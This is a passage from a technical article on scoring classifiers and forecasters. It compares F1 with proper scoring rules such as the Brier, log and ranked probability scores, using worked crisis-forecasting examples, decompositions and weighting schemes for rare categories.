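Choosing the best set also requires more than a probability for each label. With s labels there are 2^s possible sets, but earlier researchers had shown that about s² quantities are enough to find the best one. Zhang (2026), in *Exact Rank and Convex Calibration Dimension Lower Bounds for the Multi-Label F1*, proves that the number of outputs must grow at this rate for any method that trains by minimizing a convex loss and is guaranteed to find the best set in the limit. For 20 labels, the bounds imply that such a method needs between 140 and 381 outputs per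 case.

### Training a model for F1

Choosing a threshold after training works well if the model ranks cases correctly, but simple models often cannot. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) considers models that separate positives from negatives with a straight line. The line that ordinary training produces can have a very different slope from the line with the best F1, and moving the threshold shifts the line without changing its slope.

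They instead train the model for F1 from the start. Maximizing F1 is equivalent to minimizing a weighted sum of errors, and they use this to design training methods with guarantees that hold for finite amounts of data and for the type of model being trained. Earlier guarantees held only in the limit of infinite data and for unrestricted models. Mohri and Zhong extend the approach to cases with several labels and report better results than earlier methods on large collections of images and news stories.

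These methods make it easier to get a high F1, but they do not change which labels maximise it. A model whose highest achievable F1 on crises is 0.32 would still reach that score by issuing a warning whenever the risk is at least 16%.

### Is it legitimate to aim at F1?

A forecaster who knows that F1 will be the score is not being dishonest by calling a 20% risk a "crisis". If the organisers of a contest ask for labels and say they will score them by F1, each label is a decision about how to score well, not a statement of what the forecaster believes. Competitors who name the most probable outcome are answering a different question. This argument seems right for a contest, provided that nobody later presents the labels as the forecasters' beliefs. A forecaster who publishes such labels for other people to use should at least publish the probability threshold used to choose them.

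The reply also requires forecasters to tune their thresholds on separate data. If they choose the threshold that scores best on the test cases, the reported F1 will tend to be too high. Lipton and colleagues call this a "winner's curse" and show that F1 is especially prone to it. Suppose a model with no skill gives random scores to 300 cases, 15 of them crises. Calling every case a crisis gives an F1 of 0.095. Calling only the top-scoring case a crisis usually gives an F1 of zero, but one time in 20 that case is a crisis and the F1 is 0.125. When that happens, someone tuning on the sample would choose a very high threshold, which would do badly on new cases.

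This particular mistake can happen in samples of up to roughly 400 cases at 5% prevalence, and up to about a million at a prevalence of one in 1,000. Ye and colleagues' theoretical bounds also suggest that rarer categories need more data before a sample's F1 is a reliable guide.

Forecasters can use their probabilities to calculate which labels have the highest expected F1, instead of tuning a threshold. Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated test sets of 100 cases at 5% prevalence. With the true probabilities, direct calculation averaged an F1 of 0.63, against 0.61 for a tuned threshold. With a model that could not represent how rare the positives were, direct calculation averaged only 0.37, while a tuned threshold still averaged 0.61. Tuning is therefore safer when the probabilities may be badly calibrated, and direct calculation is better when they are good and the category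 is rare.

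## What do proper scoring rules reward?

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who thinks a case has a 20% risk of crisis should report 20%, however predictable the other cases are. A forecaster aiming for the best expected F1 would instead have to label the case "crisis" or "no crisis", and the better label could depend on the other cases in the batch.

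The idea comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were tempted to "hedge" because they often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather. He wanted a scoring system that would not influence forecasters in any undesirable way, and thought this was possible if they stated probabilities.

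### Proper and strictly proper scores

Let p₁, …, pₙ be the probabilities that a forecaster believes and q₁, …, qₙ the ones they report. If category i occurs, they receive a score S(q, i), where lower is better. Their expected score is the average over the outcomes they think possible, Σ pᵢS(q, i). The score is proper if, for every p and q,

Σ pᵢS(p, i) ≤ Σ pᵢS(q, i).

A scoring rule is proper if no false report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every false report has a worse expected score.

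Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea at least to Good in 1952, and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of the condition to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. One is the linear score, which is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, uses a fair die to show the problem. A forecaster who knows that the chance of a six is about 17% expects a linear score of 0.72 for reporting 17%, but 0.80 for reporting 5%.

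The same thing happens with three categories. Suppose a forecaster believes a case is 60% likely to be stable, 25% likely to be an improvement and 15% likely to be a crisis. Here are the expected scores for four possible reports. Zero-one loss is 0 if the category with the highest reported probability is correct and 1 if it isn't. Higher is better for the linear score, and lower is better for the others.

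| Report (stable/improvement/crisis) | Linear score | Zero-one loss | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/25/15 (honest) | 0.445 | 0.40 | 0.555 | 0.938 |
| 98/1/1 | 0.592 | 0.40 | 0.777 | 1.854 |
| 100/0/0 | 0.600 | 0.40 | 0.800 | Infinite |
| Equal thirds | 0.333 | 0.67 | 0.667 | 1.099 |

The linear score rewards the forecaster for claiming to be certain. Zero-one loss, which averages to the error rate, is proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs, but every forecast that gives "stable" the highest probability gets the same score. Of these scores, only the Brier and log scores give the honest forecast a better expected score than any other forecast.

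A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true beliefs, so it makes honesty the best strategy only for those who want the best average score. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (a paper on eliciting beliefs) points out that we need to know a forecaster's attitude to uncertainty before relying on a proper score to reveal their beliefs. A forecaster who badly wants to avoid a terrible score might move every probability towards the middle.

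### Why the Brier score is strictly proper

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the outcomes, where the outcome is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others. It ranges from 0, for giving the right category a probability of 1, to 2, for giving a wrong category a probability of 1.

To prove that it is strictly proper, take one category, j. The forecaster believes that it will occur with probability pⱼ, in which case it contributes (1 − qⱼ)² to the score. Otherwise it contributes qⱼ². The expected contribution is

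pⱼ(1 − qⱼ)² + (1 − pⱼ)qⱼ² = pⱼ − 2pⱼqⱼ + qⱼ² = pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + (qⱼ − pⱼ)².

Adding up the categories gives

expected Brier score = Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + Σ (qⱼ − pⱼ)².

The forecaster's report does not affect the first sum. The second is the squared distance between report and belief, which is zero only if they are identical. In the table, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.555, and reporting 98/1/1 adds 0.38² + 0.24² + 0.14², or 0.222.

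A forecaster with no information about individual cases should report the base rates every time. If we replace the beliefs in the formula with the categories' observed frequencies, it gives the average score for repeating one forecast. The best repeated forecast matches those frequencies and scores 1 − Σπ². In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained on three occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19, while reporting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, and reporting 20% would have scored 0.44.

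In the running example, the base-rate forecast of 80/15/5 gets a Brier score of 0.335, which is better than the 0.40 from forecasting "stable" with certainty every time. The Brier score thus rewards an uninformed forecaster for reporting the base rates rather than claiming certainty, whereas F1 on a single category rewards naming that category every time.

### Why the log score is strictly proper

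The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Its expected value splits in a similar way:

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the forecaster's beliefs, which measures how uncertain the forecaster is. It is zero if they are sure of the outcome and highest if they think all the outcomes are equally likely. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the extra loss a forecaster should expect from reporting q while believing p.

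This extra loss is never negative. The logarithm of a positive number x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this to each ratio qᵢ/pᵢ gives

Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) ≤ 0,

because the reported probabilities cannot sum to more than one. Reversing the sign shows that the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only when q = p. For the forecaster in the table, the entropy is 0.938 and reporting 98/1/1 adds a divergence of 0.917.

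The log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. As Metaculus shows, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by only 0.009 if the forecaster is right but worsens it by 2.3 if they are wrong. Giving zero probability to an outcome that occurs makes the score infinitely bad.

Unlike the Brier score, the log score does not depend on how the forecaster divided probability among the outcomes that did not occur. If a case turns out stable, reports of 60/25/15 and 60/39/1 both get a log score of 0.511, but their Brier scores are 0.245 and 0.312. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, cites a proof that, with more than two outcomes, the log score is the only proper score with this property. Gneiting and Raftery quote the statistician Bernardo, who defended the property by arguing that only the probability near the true value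 should count when we judge a scientist's conclusions, but they note that atmospheric scientists have argued otherwise.

### How to construct a proper score

There are infinitely many strictly proper scores, and a result that Gneiting and Raftery credit to McCarthy and Savage shows how to construct them. With two outcomes, a forecaster who reports a crisis probability of q gets one score if a crisis occurs and another if it doesn't. For a given q, their expected score plotted against the true probability is therefore a straight line.

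Now draw any smooth curve H that bends downwards, such as an arch, and give each report q the line that touches the curve at q. Such a curve lies below all the lines that touch it. At a true probability of p, the lowest line is therefore the one that touches the curve at p, which belongs to the honest report. The two scores for reporting q are the heights of its line at the two ends:

- If a crisis occurs: H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q).
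- If no crisis occurs: H(q) − qH′(q).

If H(q) = 2q(1 − q), we get 2(1 − q)² and 2q², which is the two-category Brier score. If H is the entropy, we get the log score. Savage's 1971 work covered any finite number of outcomes, with planes in place of the lines, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of the result.

### Scores for ordered categories

Neither the Brier score nor the log score accounts for how close two categories are. If the categories have a natural order, such as crisis, stability and improvement, we may want to penalize a forecaster who expected stability less than one who expected improvement when a crisis occurs.

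The ranked probability score does this by turning the forecast into a series of yes-or-no questions. Let Qₖ be the reported probability that the outcome is among the first k categories, and let Oₖ be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Then

RPS = Σ (Qₖ − Oₖ)²,

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. For three categories there are two questions: "Is it a crisis?" and "Is it a crisis or stable?" Suppose that a crisis occurs, so that the answer to both is yes:

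| Report (crisis/stable/improvement) | Brier score | Log score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/80/10 | 1.46 | 2.30 | 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 |
| 10/10/80 | 1.46 | 2.30 | 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45 |

Both forecasters gave the crisis a 10% chance, so they get the same log score. They also get the same Brier score, because both put 80% on one wrong category and 10% on the other. The forecaster who expected an improvement gets a much worse ranked probability score.

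This score is also strictly proper. Each term is a squared error on one yes-or-no question, so its expected value is lowest when Qₖ matches the forecaster's belief, and the values of Qₖ determine the probability of each category. The score is suitable only when the categories have a meaningful order. For quantities such as temperature, the continuous ranked probability score adds up squared errors over every possible threshold. Waghmare and Ziegel call it the most popular score for such variables in meteorology. When the forecast is a single number, this continuous score equals the absolute error.

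### What the probabilities add in the crisis example

The table compares four forecasts on the two-category question of crisis or no crisis. One is the earlier model's calibrated forecast, which gave 200 of 1,000 cases a 20% risk of crisis and the other 800 a risk of 1.25%. The last column shows the crisis F1 if each forecaster names the more likely outcome.

| Crisis probabilities reported | Brier score | Log score | Crisis F1 |
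|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every case (base rate) | 0.095 | 0.199 | 0.00 |
| 20% for 200 cases, 1.25% for 800 | 0.084 | 0.154 | 0.00 |
| 90% for 10 cases, 16.3% for 190, 1.25% for 800 | 0.073 | 0.142 | 0.30 |
| 60% for 200 cases, 1.25% for 800 | 0.148 | 0.221 | 0.32 |

The model has found a group of cases with 16 times the risk of the rest. Both proper scores reward this, but the labels do not show it. The forecaster in the third row is better informed, and its extra knowledge improves the Brier and log scores without raising the best achievable F1.

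In the last row, a forecaster exaggerates the 20% risk to 60% so that the 200 cases count as crisis warnings. This gives the highest F1 in the table but the worst Brier and log scores, worse than reporting 5% every time.

### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

An average score can be poor because the probabilities are wrong, because the forecaster cannot tell risky cases from safe ones, or because the outcomes are hard to predict. Murphy separated these influences on the Brier score in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). A simpler derivation, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, compares the scores of three forecasts:

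- the forecast as issued, with score S;
- a recalibrated version, with score S_C, which replaces each reported probability with the frequency that followed it;
- the base-rate forecast, with score S_R.

The average score is then

S = (S − S_C) − (S_R − S_C) + S_R.

The first bracket is miscalibration, the loss from reporting probabilities that don't match the observed frequencies. The second is discrimination, which measures how much the recalibrated forecast improves on the base rates. Meteorologists usually call these two terms "reliability" and "resolution". The final term, S_R, is the uncertainty in the outcomes, which is the same for everyone forecasting the same cases.

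The forecaster who exaggerated has a Brier score of 0.148, which is 0.064 − 0.011 + 0.095. Recalibration would turn 60% back into 20% and remove the calibration error of 0.064. The discrimination of 0.011 is the same as the honest model's, because both forecasters separated the same 200 cases from the other 800. The better-informed forecaster's discrimination is 0.022.

Brier found miscalibration in a series of 85 rain forecasts. It rained only half of the times when forecasters put the chance at 80% or more.

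*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) applied the decomposition to day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. Its Brier scores count the squared error of the flare probability only, so they are half as large as the two-category scores above. The uncertainty term was 0.211 for every forecaster.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
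|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

The Dublin forecast has the worst score, but it discriminates almost as well as the Belgian one. Subtracting its miscalibration lowers its score to 0.159, compared with about 0.158 for the Belgian forecast and 0.177 for the Korean one. This matters to anyone choosing a forecast to improve because, as Zhu and Ebert explain, statistical corrections can in principle fix calibration afterwards but cannot add resolution.

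*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that the same decomposition works for every proper score. It also shows that a forecaster who is better informed, in a precise sense, gets a better resolution term. A proper score therefore rewards both honest probabilities and knowledge of the cases.

Estimates of the components can be misleading in small samples. If a forecaster reports a different probability for every case, each "frequency that followed" is 0 or 1, and the recalibrated forecast looks perfect. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that components calculated from a sample overstate what recalibration could achieve. Grouping similar probabilities helps, but the results then depend on the groups. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead derive the groups from the data, merging neighbouring ones until the observed frequency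 never falls as the reported probability rises.

### The Brier score as an average over cost ratios

The two-category Brier score also measures how useful a forecast is to people who weigh false alarms against missed crises differently. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of θ and a missed crisis causes a loss of 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. A missed crisis is then (1 − θ)/θ times as bad as a false alarm, and a user who trusts the forecast should act when the reported probability q is above θ.

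Now average the loss over users with every value of θ, giving all values equal weight. If a crisis occurs, the users who failed to act are those with θ above q. Each loses 1 − θ, so the average loss is

∫ (1 − θ) dθ from q to 1 = (1 − q)²/2.

If no crisis occurs, the users who acted needlessly are those with θ below q, and the average loss is

∫ θ dθ from 0 to q = q²/2.

The two-category Brier score is 2(1 − q)² in the first case and 2q² in the second, so it is four times the average loss.

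In the crisis example, the whole improvement in the Brier score, from 0.095 to 0.084, comes from users with θ between 0.0125 and 0.2, who consider a missed crisis between 4 and 79 times as bad as a false alarm. The model doesn't change what other users do, because those with θ above 0.2 would never act under either the base-rate forecast or the model's, and those with θ below 0.0125 would always act under both. Users who know that their ratio lies outside this range can ignore the improvement.

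Other proper scores weight the users differently. Gneiting and Raftery describe Schervish's result that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no question is a weighted combination of these users' losses. The log score gives each θ a weight of 1/[θ(1 − θ)], which emphasizes users with very unequal costs. The error rate puts all the weight on θ = 0.5, where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

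Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the average loss against θ and call the resulting plot a Murphy curve. If one forecast's curve is lower at every θ, that forecast is better for every user and under every proper score. If the curves cross, which forecast is better depends on the weights.

Weighting all values of θ equally is still a choice, and it may not suit a rare outcome. But those weights are the same for every forecaster, whereas the relative weight F1 gives to misses and false alarms changes with the forecaster's own results.

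### Scoring labels as if they were certainties

Models A and B gave only labels, so we can calculate their Brier scores only by assuming probabilities. The simplest assumption is that each model gave its chosen label a probability of one. A correct label then scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2, so, as Resin notes, the Brier score is twice the error rate. The Brier score is 0.25 for Model A and 0.41 for Model B.

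On this assumption, both models have an infinite log score, because each gave zero probability to an outcome that occurred. One such mistake in 1,000 cases would have made the score infinite. The Korean solar flare forecast also had an infinite log score, although its forecasters did state probabilities.

Model B's score of 0.41 is worse than the base-rate forecast's 0.335, but this doesn't mean that its labels are less informative than the base rates. Of its 110 crisis labels, 40 were right. If the model issued them because the risk was above some threshold, they didn't mean that a crisis was certain, and the score penalizes the model because we treated each label as a forecast with a probability of 1.

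We can instead recalibrate the labels, by replacing each one with the frequencies that followed it. Model B's "crisis" then becomes a forecast of 36% crisis, 55% stable and 9% improvement. This gives the following scores:

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates for every case | 0.335 | 0.613 |
| Model A, labels as certainties | 0.250 | Infinite |
| Model B, labels as certainties | 0.410 | Infinite |
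| Model A, recalibrated labels | 0.222 | 0.441 |
| Model B, recalibrated labels | 0.234 | 0.410 |

Most of the gap between the models disappears. Model A is now slightly ahead on the Brier score, and Model B is slightly ahead on the log score. Both models do much better than the base rates. These scores are a little too favorable because the frequencies come from the same 1,000 cases that we are scoring.

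Even the recalibrated scores measure only the information in the labels. Model A's original probabilities may have distinguished safer from riskier cases within its "stable" label, and the recalibrated labels lose that distinction. The confusion matrices therefore don't show which model had the better probabilities.

### Skill scores and their limits

A Brier score of 0.084 means little without a comparison, since forecasting rare events gives low scores even to people with no skill. A skill score measures the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

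skill = (S_ref − S) / (S_ref − S_perfect).

A perfect forecast has a Brier or log score of zero, so skill on either score is 1 − S/S_ref, where S is the forecast's score and S_ref is the reference's. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the reference and a negative value is worse than the reference. With base rates as the reference, the model that reported risks of 20% and 1.25% has a Brier skill of 0.12 and a log skill of 0.23. The forecaster who exaggerated has a Brier skill of −0.56. Ferrer normalizes expected costs similarly, dividing them by the lowest expected cost possible when making the same decision every time.

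A forecaster can get a low skill score without having done badly. If nobody could have known more than which 200 cases carried a 20% risk, 0.12 is the best score anyone could have achieved. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of cases mix the forecaster's performance with how predictable the cases were. Skill scores are meant to correct for this, but using base rates as the reference corrects only for how common the outcomes were, not for how much anyone could have known about each case.

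Skill scores are also generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, because the reference forecast's score depends on what happens. Suppose we calculate a Brier skill score for each case, using a reference forecast of a 5% risk of a crisis, and then average the results. The reference forecast scores 1.805 if there is a crisis and 0.005 if there isn't. Dividing by these numbers makes a squared error count 361 times as much when there is no crisis as when there is one. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% would get the best expected skill score by reporting about 0.07%.

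Averaging the scores over all the cases before dividing greatly reduces the problem, since one outcome then hardly affects the reference's average. Gneiting and Raftery report Murphy's finding that, for the Brier skill score, the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Alternatively, subtracting the reference's score without dividing by it keeps the score proper, because the forecaster cannot influence the reference's score.

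Metaculus avoids the problem by using a reference forecast that gives every outcome the same probability. The reference's log score is the same whatever happens, so dividing by it keeps the score proper. The resulting "Baseline score" is 0 for equal probabilities and 100 for a perfect forecast. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely expects 28 points for reporting 80%, but −34 for reporting 99%. Metaculus also limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which prevents infinite losses.

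Equal probabilities are an easy reference to beat when one outcome is rare. When predicting whether a crisis will occur, a forecaster who knows only the 5% base rate could report it every time and average about 71 points out of 100.

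## Do proper scoring rules deal with rare categories?

Proper scoring rules never reward a forecaster for misreporting the risk of a rare outcome, but a model that is useless at forecasting that outcome can still get a good average score. Evaluators can give the rare category more influence and keep the score proper, but not by the most obvious method, which is to count each rare case more heavily.

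### A model that misses every crisis

Suppose a model forecasts the 1,000 cases in the running example. For every stable case and every improvement, it gives the right category a probability of 98% and the other two 1% each. But it can't recognize crises, and reports 98% stable, 1% improvement and 1% crisis for all 50.

| Score | Model | Base rates | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, all three categories | 0.098 | 0.335 | 0.71 |
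| Log, all three categories | 0.249 | 0.613 | 0.59 |
| Brier, crisis or no crisis | 0.098 | 0.095 | −0.03 |
| Log, crisis or no crisis | 0.240 | 0.199 | −0.21 |

Over all three categories, the model has a much better Brier score than the base-rate forecast. On the crisis question alone it does worse, because it gives every case a 1% risk when the true frequency is 5%. The overall score barely reflects this because errors in the crisis probability contribute so little to it. The base-rate forecast scores 0.335, of which 0.160 comes from errors in the probability of "stable", 0.128 from "improvement" and only 0.048 from "crisis". The simplest way to find the problem is to calculate a one-versus-rest score for each category and compare it with the score from forecasting that category's base rate.

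The log score is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors in small probabilities. The expected Brier penalty for an error depends only on its size, so reporting 1% when the risk is 5% adds 0.0032 to the expected two-category score, as does reporting 46% when the risk is 50%. The first error raises the expected log score by 0.041 and the second by 0.003, so the log score penalizes the fivefold underestimate about 13 times as heavily.

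Rare outcomes also make scores noisy. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated a forecaster who knew every true risk. In samples of 300 cases, the median Brier score was 0.054, and 95% of the scores fell between 0.037 and 0.074. Adding ten percentage points to every forecast raised the median only to 0.064, well inside that range. A single Brier score from a few hundred cases is therefore weak evidence of how well someone forecasts a rare event. Two forecasters are easier to tell apart when they face the same cases, because much of the noise affects both scores.

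Whether a rare category *should* have little influence depends on what it costs to miss. If a missed crisis is equally bad however rare crises are, a category with few cases causes little of the total loss, and the average is right to reflect that. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, argues that in areas such as banking supervision the cost of a miss instead grows roughly in proportion to 1/π. He worries that proper scores may underweight extreme outcomes, and proposes grading alarms by

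Se / [α(1 − Sp) + 1 − α],

where α, between 0 and 1, expresses how much an institution minds false alarms. This doesn't depend on prevalence, but the choice of α matters a great deal. On crises, Model B beats Model A by 1.49 to 0.79 when α is 0.5, and loses by 9.6 to 19.6 when α is 0.99. The assumption about costs is also the one that Ferrer found behind the balanced error rate. It may hold for bank failures, but each application needs its own argument for it.

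### Weighting each case by its category

Many evaluators would try to fix the problem by multiplying each case's score by a weight wᵢ that is larger for rarer categories, such as 1/π. A forecaster who believes p and reports q then expects a score of

Σ pᵢwᵢS(q, i).

Let W be the sum of the products pᵢwᵢ, and let rᵢ = pᵢwᵢ/W. These rᵢ add up to one, so they form a set of probabilities, and the expected score becomes

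W × Σ rᵢS(q, i).

Apart from the factor W, which the report cannot change, this is the score that someone with beliefs r would expect. If S is strictly proper, the best report is therefore r, not p. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, credit the general result to Gneiting and Ranjan. Here is what it means for two cases in the running example:

| | Stable | Improvement | Crisis |
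|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (1/π) | 1.25 | 6.67 | 20 |
| First case: belief | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| First case: best report | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Second case: belief | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Second case: best report | 14% | 31% | 55% |

In the first case, the forecaster knows only the base rates and should claim that all three outcomes are equally likely. In the second, they should report that a crisis is more likely than not, even though they believe its probability is 15%. These reports will mislead readers who don't know the weights. Readers who do can undo the distortion by dividing each reported probability by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to one.

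One fix is for the evaluator to make the same conversion before scoring. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) do this for yes-or-no medical forecasts in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. They reweight the cases to represent a population where the disease is more or less common, and use Bayes' rule to adjust each forecast to that population. Because the evaluator makes this adjustment, the forecaster has no reason to distort the forecast. They also average a version of the log score over a range of plausible prevalences, since a hospital may not know its own prevalence in advance.

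Extending their method to three equally common categories lowers the log skill of the model that misses every crisis from 0.59 to 0.32. The lower figure estimates how well the model would do if crises were as common as stability. This estimate is reliable only if crises would still look the same in the model's input data when they were more common.

For the Brier score there is a simpler repair, which is to weight the *terms* of each score and leave the cases alone. Suppose we multiply the squared error in each category's probability by a fixed weight vⱼ, whichever outcome occurs. The expected score is then

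Σ vⱼpⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + Σ vⱼ(qⱼ − pⱼ)²,

which is still lowest when q = p. If vⱼ is 1/[π(1 − π)], the base-rate forecast has the same expected loss on each category, so "crisis" counts as much as "stable". The skill of the model that misses every crisis falls from 0.71 to 0.55. The evaluator should set the weights before seeing the outcomes, or the score will have the same slight impropriety as an ordinary skill score.

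### The forecaster's dilemma

The most extreme weighting gives crises a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, so it scores only the cases where a crisis happened. Then r puts all its probability on "crisis", and the best strategy is to predict a crisis with certainty every time. Lerch and colleagues call this the "forecaster's dilemma", because the public often judges forecasters this way. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it, without asking how often they had predicted crises that never came. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were later acquitted.

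Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulation. The outcome is a number, of which one part is predictable and the other, with twice the variance, is random. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and how much the rest varies. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the overall distribution, which is like reporting base rates. The "extremist" adds 2.5, or two and a half standard deviations of the outcome, to every perfect forecast. The table shows their continuous ranked probability scores, where lower is better:

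| Forecaster | All cases | Only the highest 5% of outcomes | All cases, weighted towards high thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

When only the cases with the highest outcomes are scored, the extremist forecaster scores better than the perfect one. This also happens with the log score. Outcomes are extreme partly by chance, so even a perfect forecast tends to be too low in the cases that turned out highest. If the outcome is highly predictable, chance plays a smaller part and the perfect forecaster scores better even on the extreme cases.

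The last column shows a remedy that keeps the score proper. The ordinary score gives equal weight to the question "Will the outcome be at most z?" for every threshold z. The weighted version gives more weight to high thresholds. Because the weights are the same whatever the outcome, forecasters still do best by answering honestly.

For a question such as "crisis or no crisis?", evaluators can weight the cost threshold θ, since there is no scale of outcomes to weight. The Brier score weights every θ equally, but any other non-negative weights also produce a proper score. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that the score is strictly proper if almost every θ has a positive weight.

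Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use this to average losses only over thresholds that users might plausibly have, from a to b. They raise every forecast below a to a, lower every forecast above b to b, calculate the Brier score, and subtract the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same changes. The result is proportional to the average loss.

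Suppose that everyone who uses the crisis forecasts considers a missed crisis between 3 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so that θ lies between 0.05 and 0.25. The calibrated model from earlier then has more skill relative to the base rates:

| Crisis probabilities reported | Brier skill, all θ | Skill, θ from 0.05 to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for 200 cases, 1.25% for 800 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 60% for 200 cases, 1.25% for 800 | −0.56 | 0.24 |

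The second row shows the drawback of restricting the range. The forecaster who exaggerated the 20% risk to 60% now scores almost as well as the honest one, because only users with θ between 0.20 and 0.25 would act differently. The restricted score is proper but not strictly proper, since reports of 25% and 60% get the same score. That seems acceptable when the forecasts are for a known group of users, but not when anyone might read them.

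Restricting the range of thresholds can change which model scores better. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before they offer her the preventive drug tamoxifen, with suggested thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues trained one model normally and another to support decisions at 2%. The second had a much worse squared error over all thresholds (0.0415 against 0.0263), but its loss between 1.66% and 3% was about 18% lower. They offer this as an answer to Assel and colleagues, who in 2017 rejected the Brier score on the grounds that it averages over thresholds no clinician would consider.

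Weighted scores do not necessarily make it easier to tell which of two forecasters is better. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests based on weighted scores generally did no better than tests based on unweighted ones. One reason is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If one of the two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to all the outcomes, as the ordinary log score does. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues that weighted scores are still useful when only one region of outcomes matters, since a forecast may be good there and poor elsewhere. Weighted scores then measure performance in that region rather than overall, and it may take more data to tell the forecasters apart. For forecasts that give a single number instead of probabilities, Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy, but *Evaluation of point forecasts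 for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) has since proposed one.

### When the wrong category comes out on top

A proper score can also prefer a forecast whose most probable category is wrong to one whose most probable category is right. Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024), in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, consider this a defect. In their example, which the table restates in terms of our categories, the outcome is an improvement:

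| Report (stable/improvement/crisis) | Brier score | Log score | Penalised Brier | Penalised log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/34/33 | 0.653 | 1.079 | 0.653 | 1.079 |
| 51/49/0 | 0.520 | 0.713 | 1.187 | 1.812 |

The first forecaster gave the right category the highest probability, but the second has the better Brier and log scores. Ahmadian and colleagues call a score "superior" if every forecast that ranks the right category first scores better than every forecast that ranks a wrong one first. To achieve this, they add a penalty whenever the top category is wrong. With n categories, the penalty is (n − 1)/n for the Brier score and ln n for the log score, which are the worst scores a forecast can get when its top category is right.

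The penalised scores are strictly proper, but the original proof wrongly assumes that an honest forecaster never incurs the penalty. Someone who honestly reports 50/30/20 should expect to give the highest probability to the wrong category half the time, for an average penalty of 0.333 on the Brier version. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) identifies this mistake and gives a correct proof. The penalty is a multiple of zero-one loss, which is proper, so forecasters can't reduce their expected penalty by misreporting. Adding a proper penalty to a strictly proper score gives a strictly proper score.

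The new proof needs a fixed rule for breaking ties. If a tie counts as correct, a forecaster who reports equal thirds is never penalized and always gets a Brier score of 0.667. The honest report of 50/30/20 has an expected Brier score of 0.62 plus an expected penalty of 0.333, for a total of 0.953. Lower scores are better, so the uninformative report scores better than the honest one. The original software counted ties as correct. This is unlikely to have affected the published results, because trained models rarely produce exact ties, but a person who knew the rule could easily exploit it.

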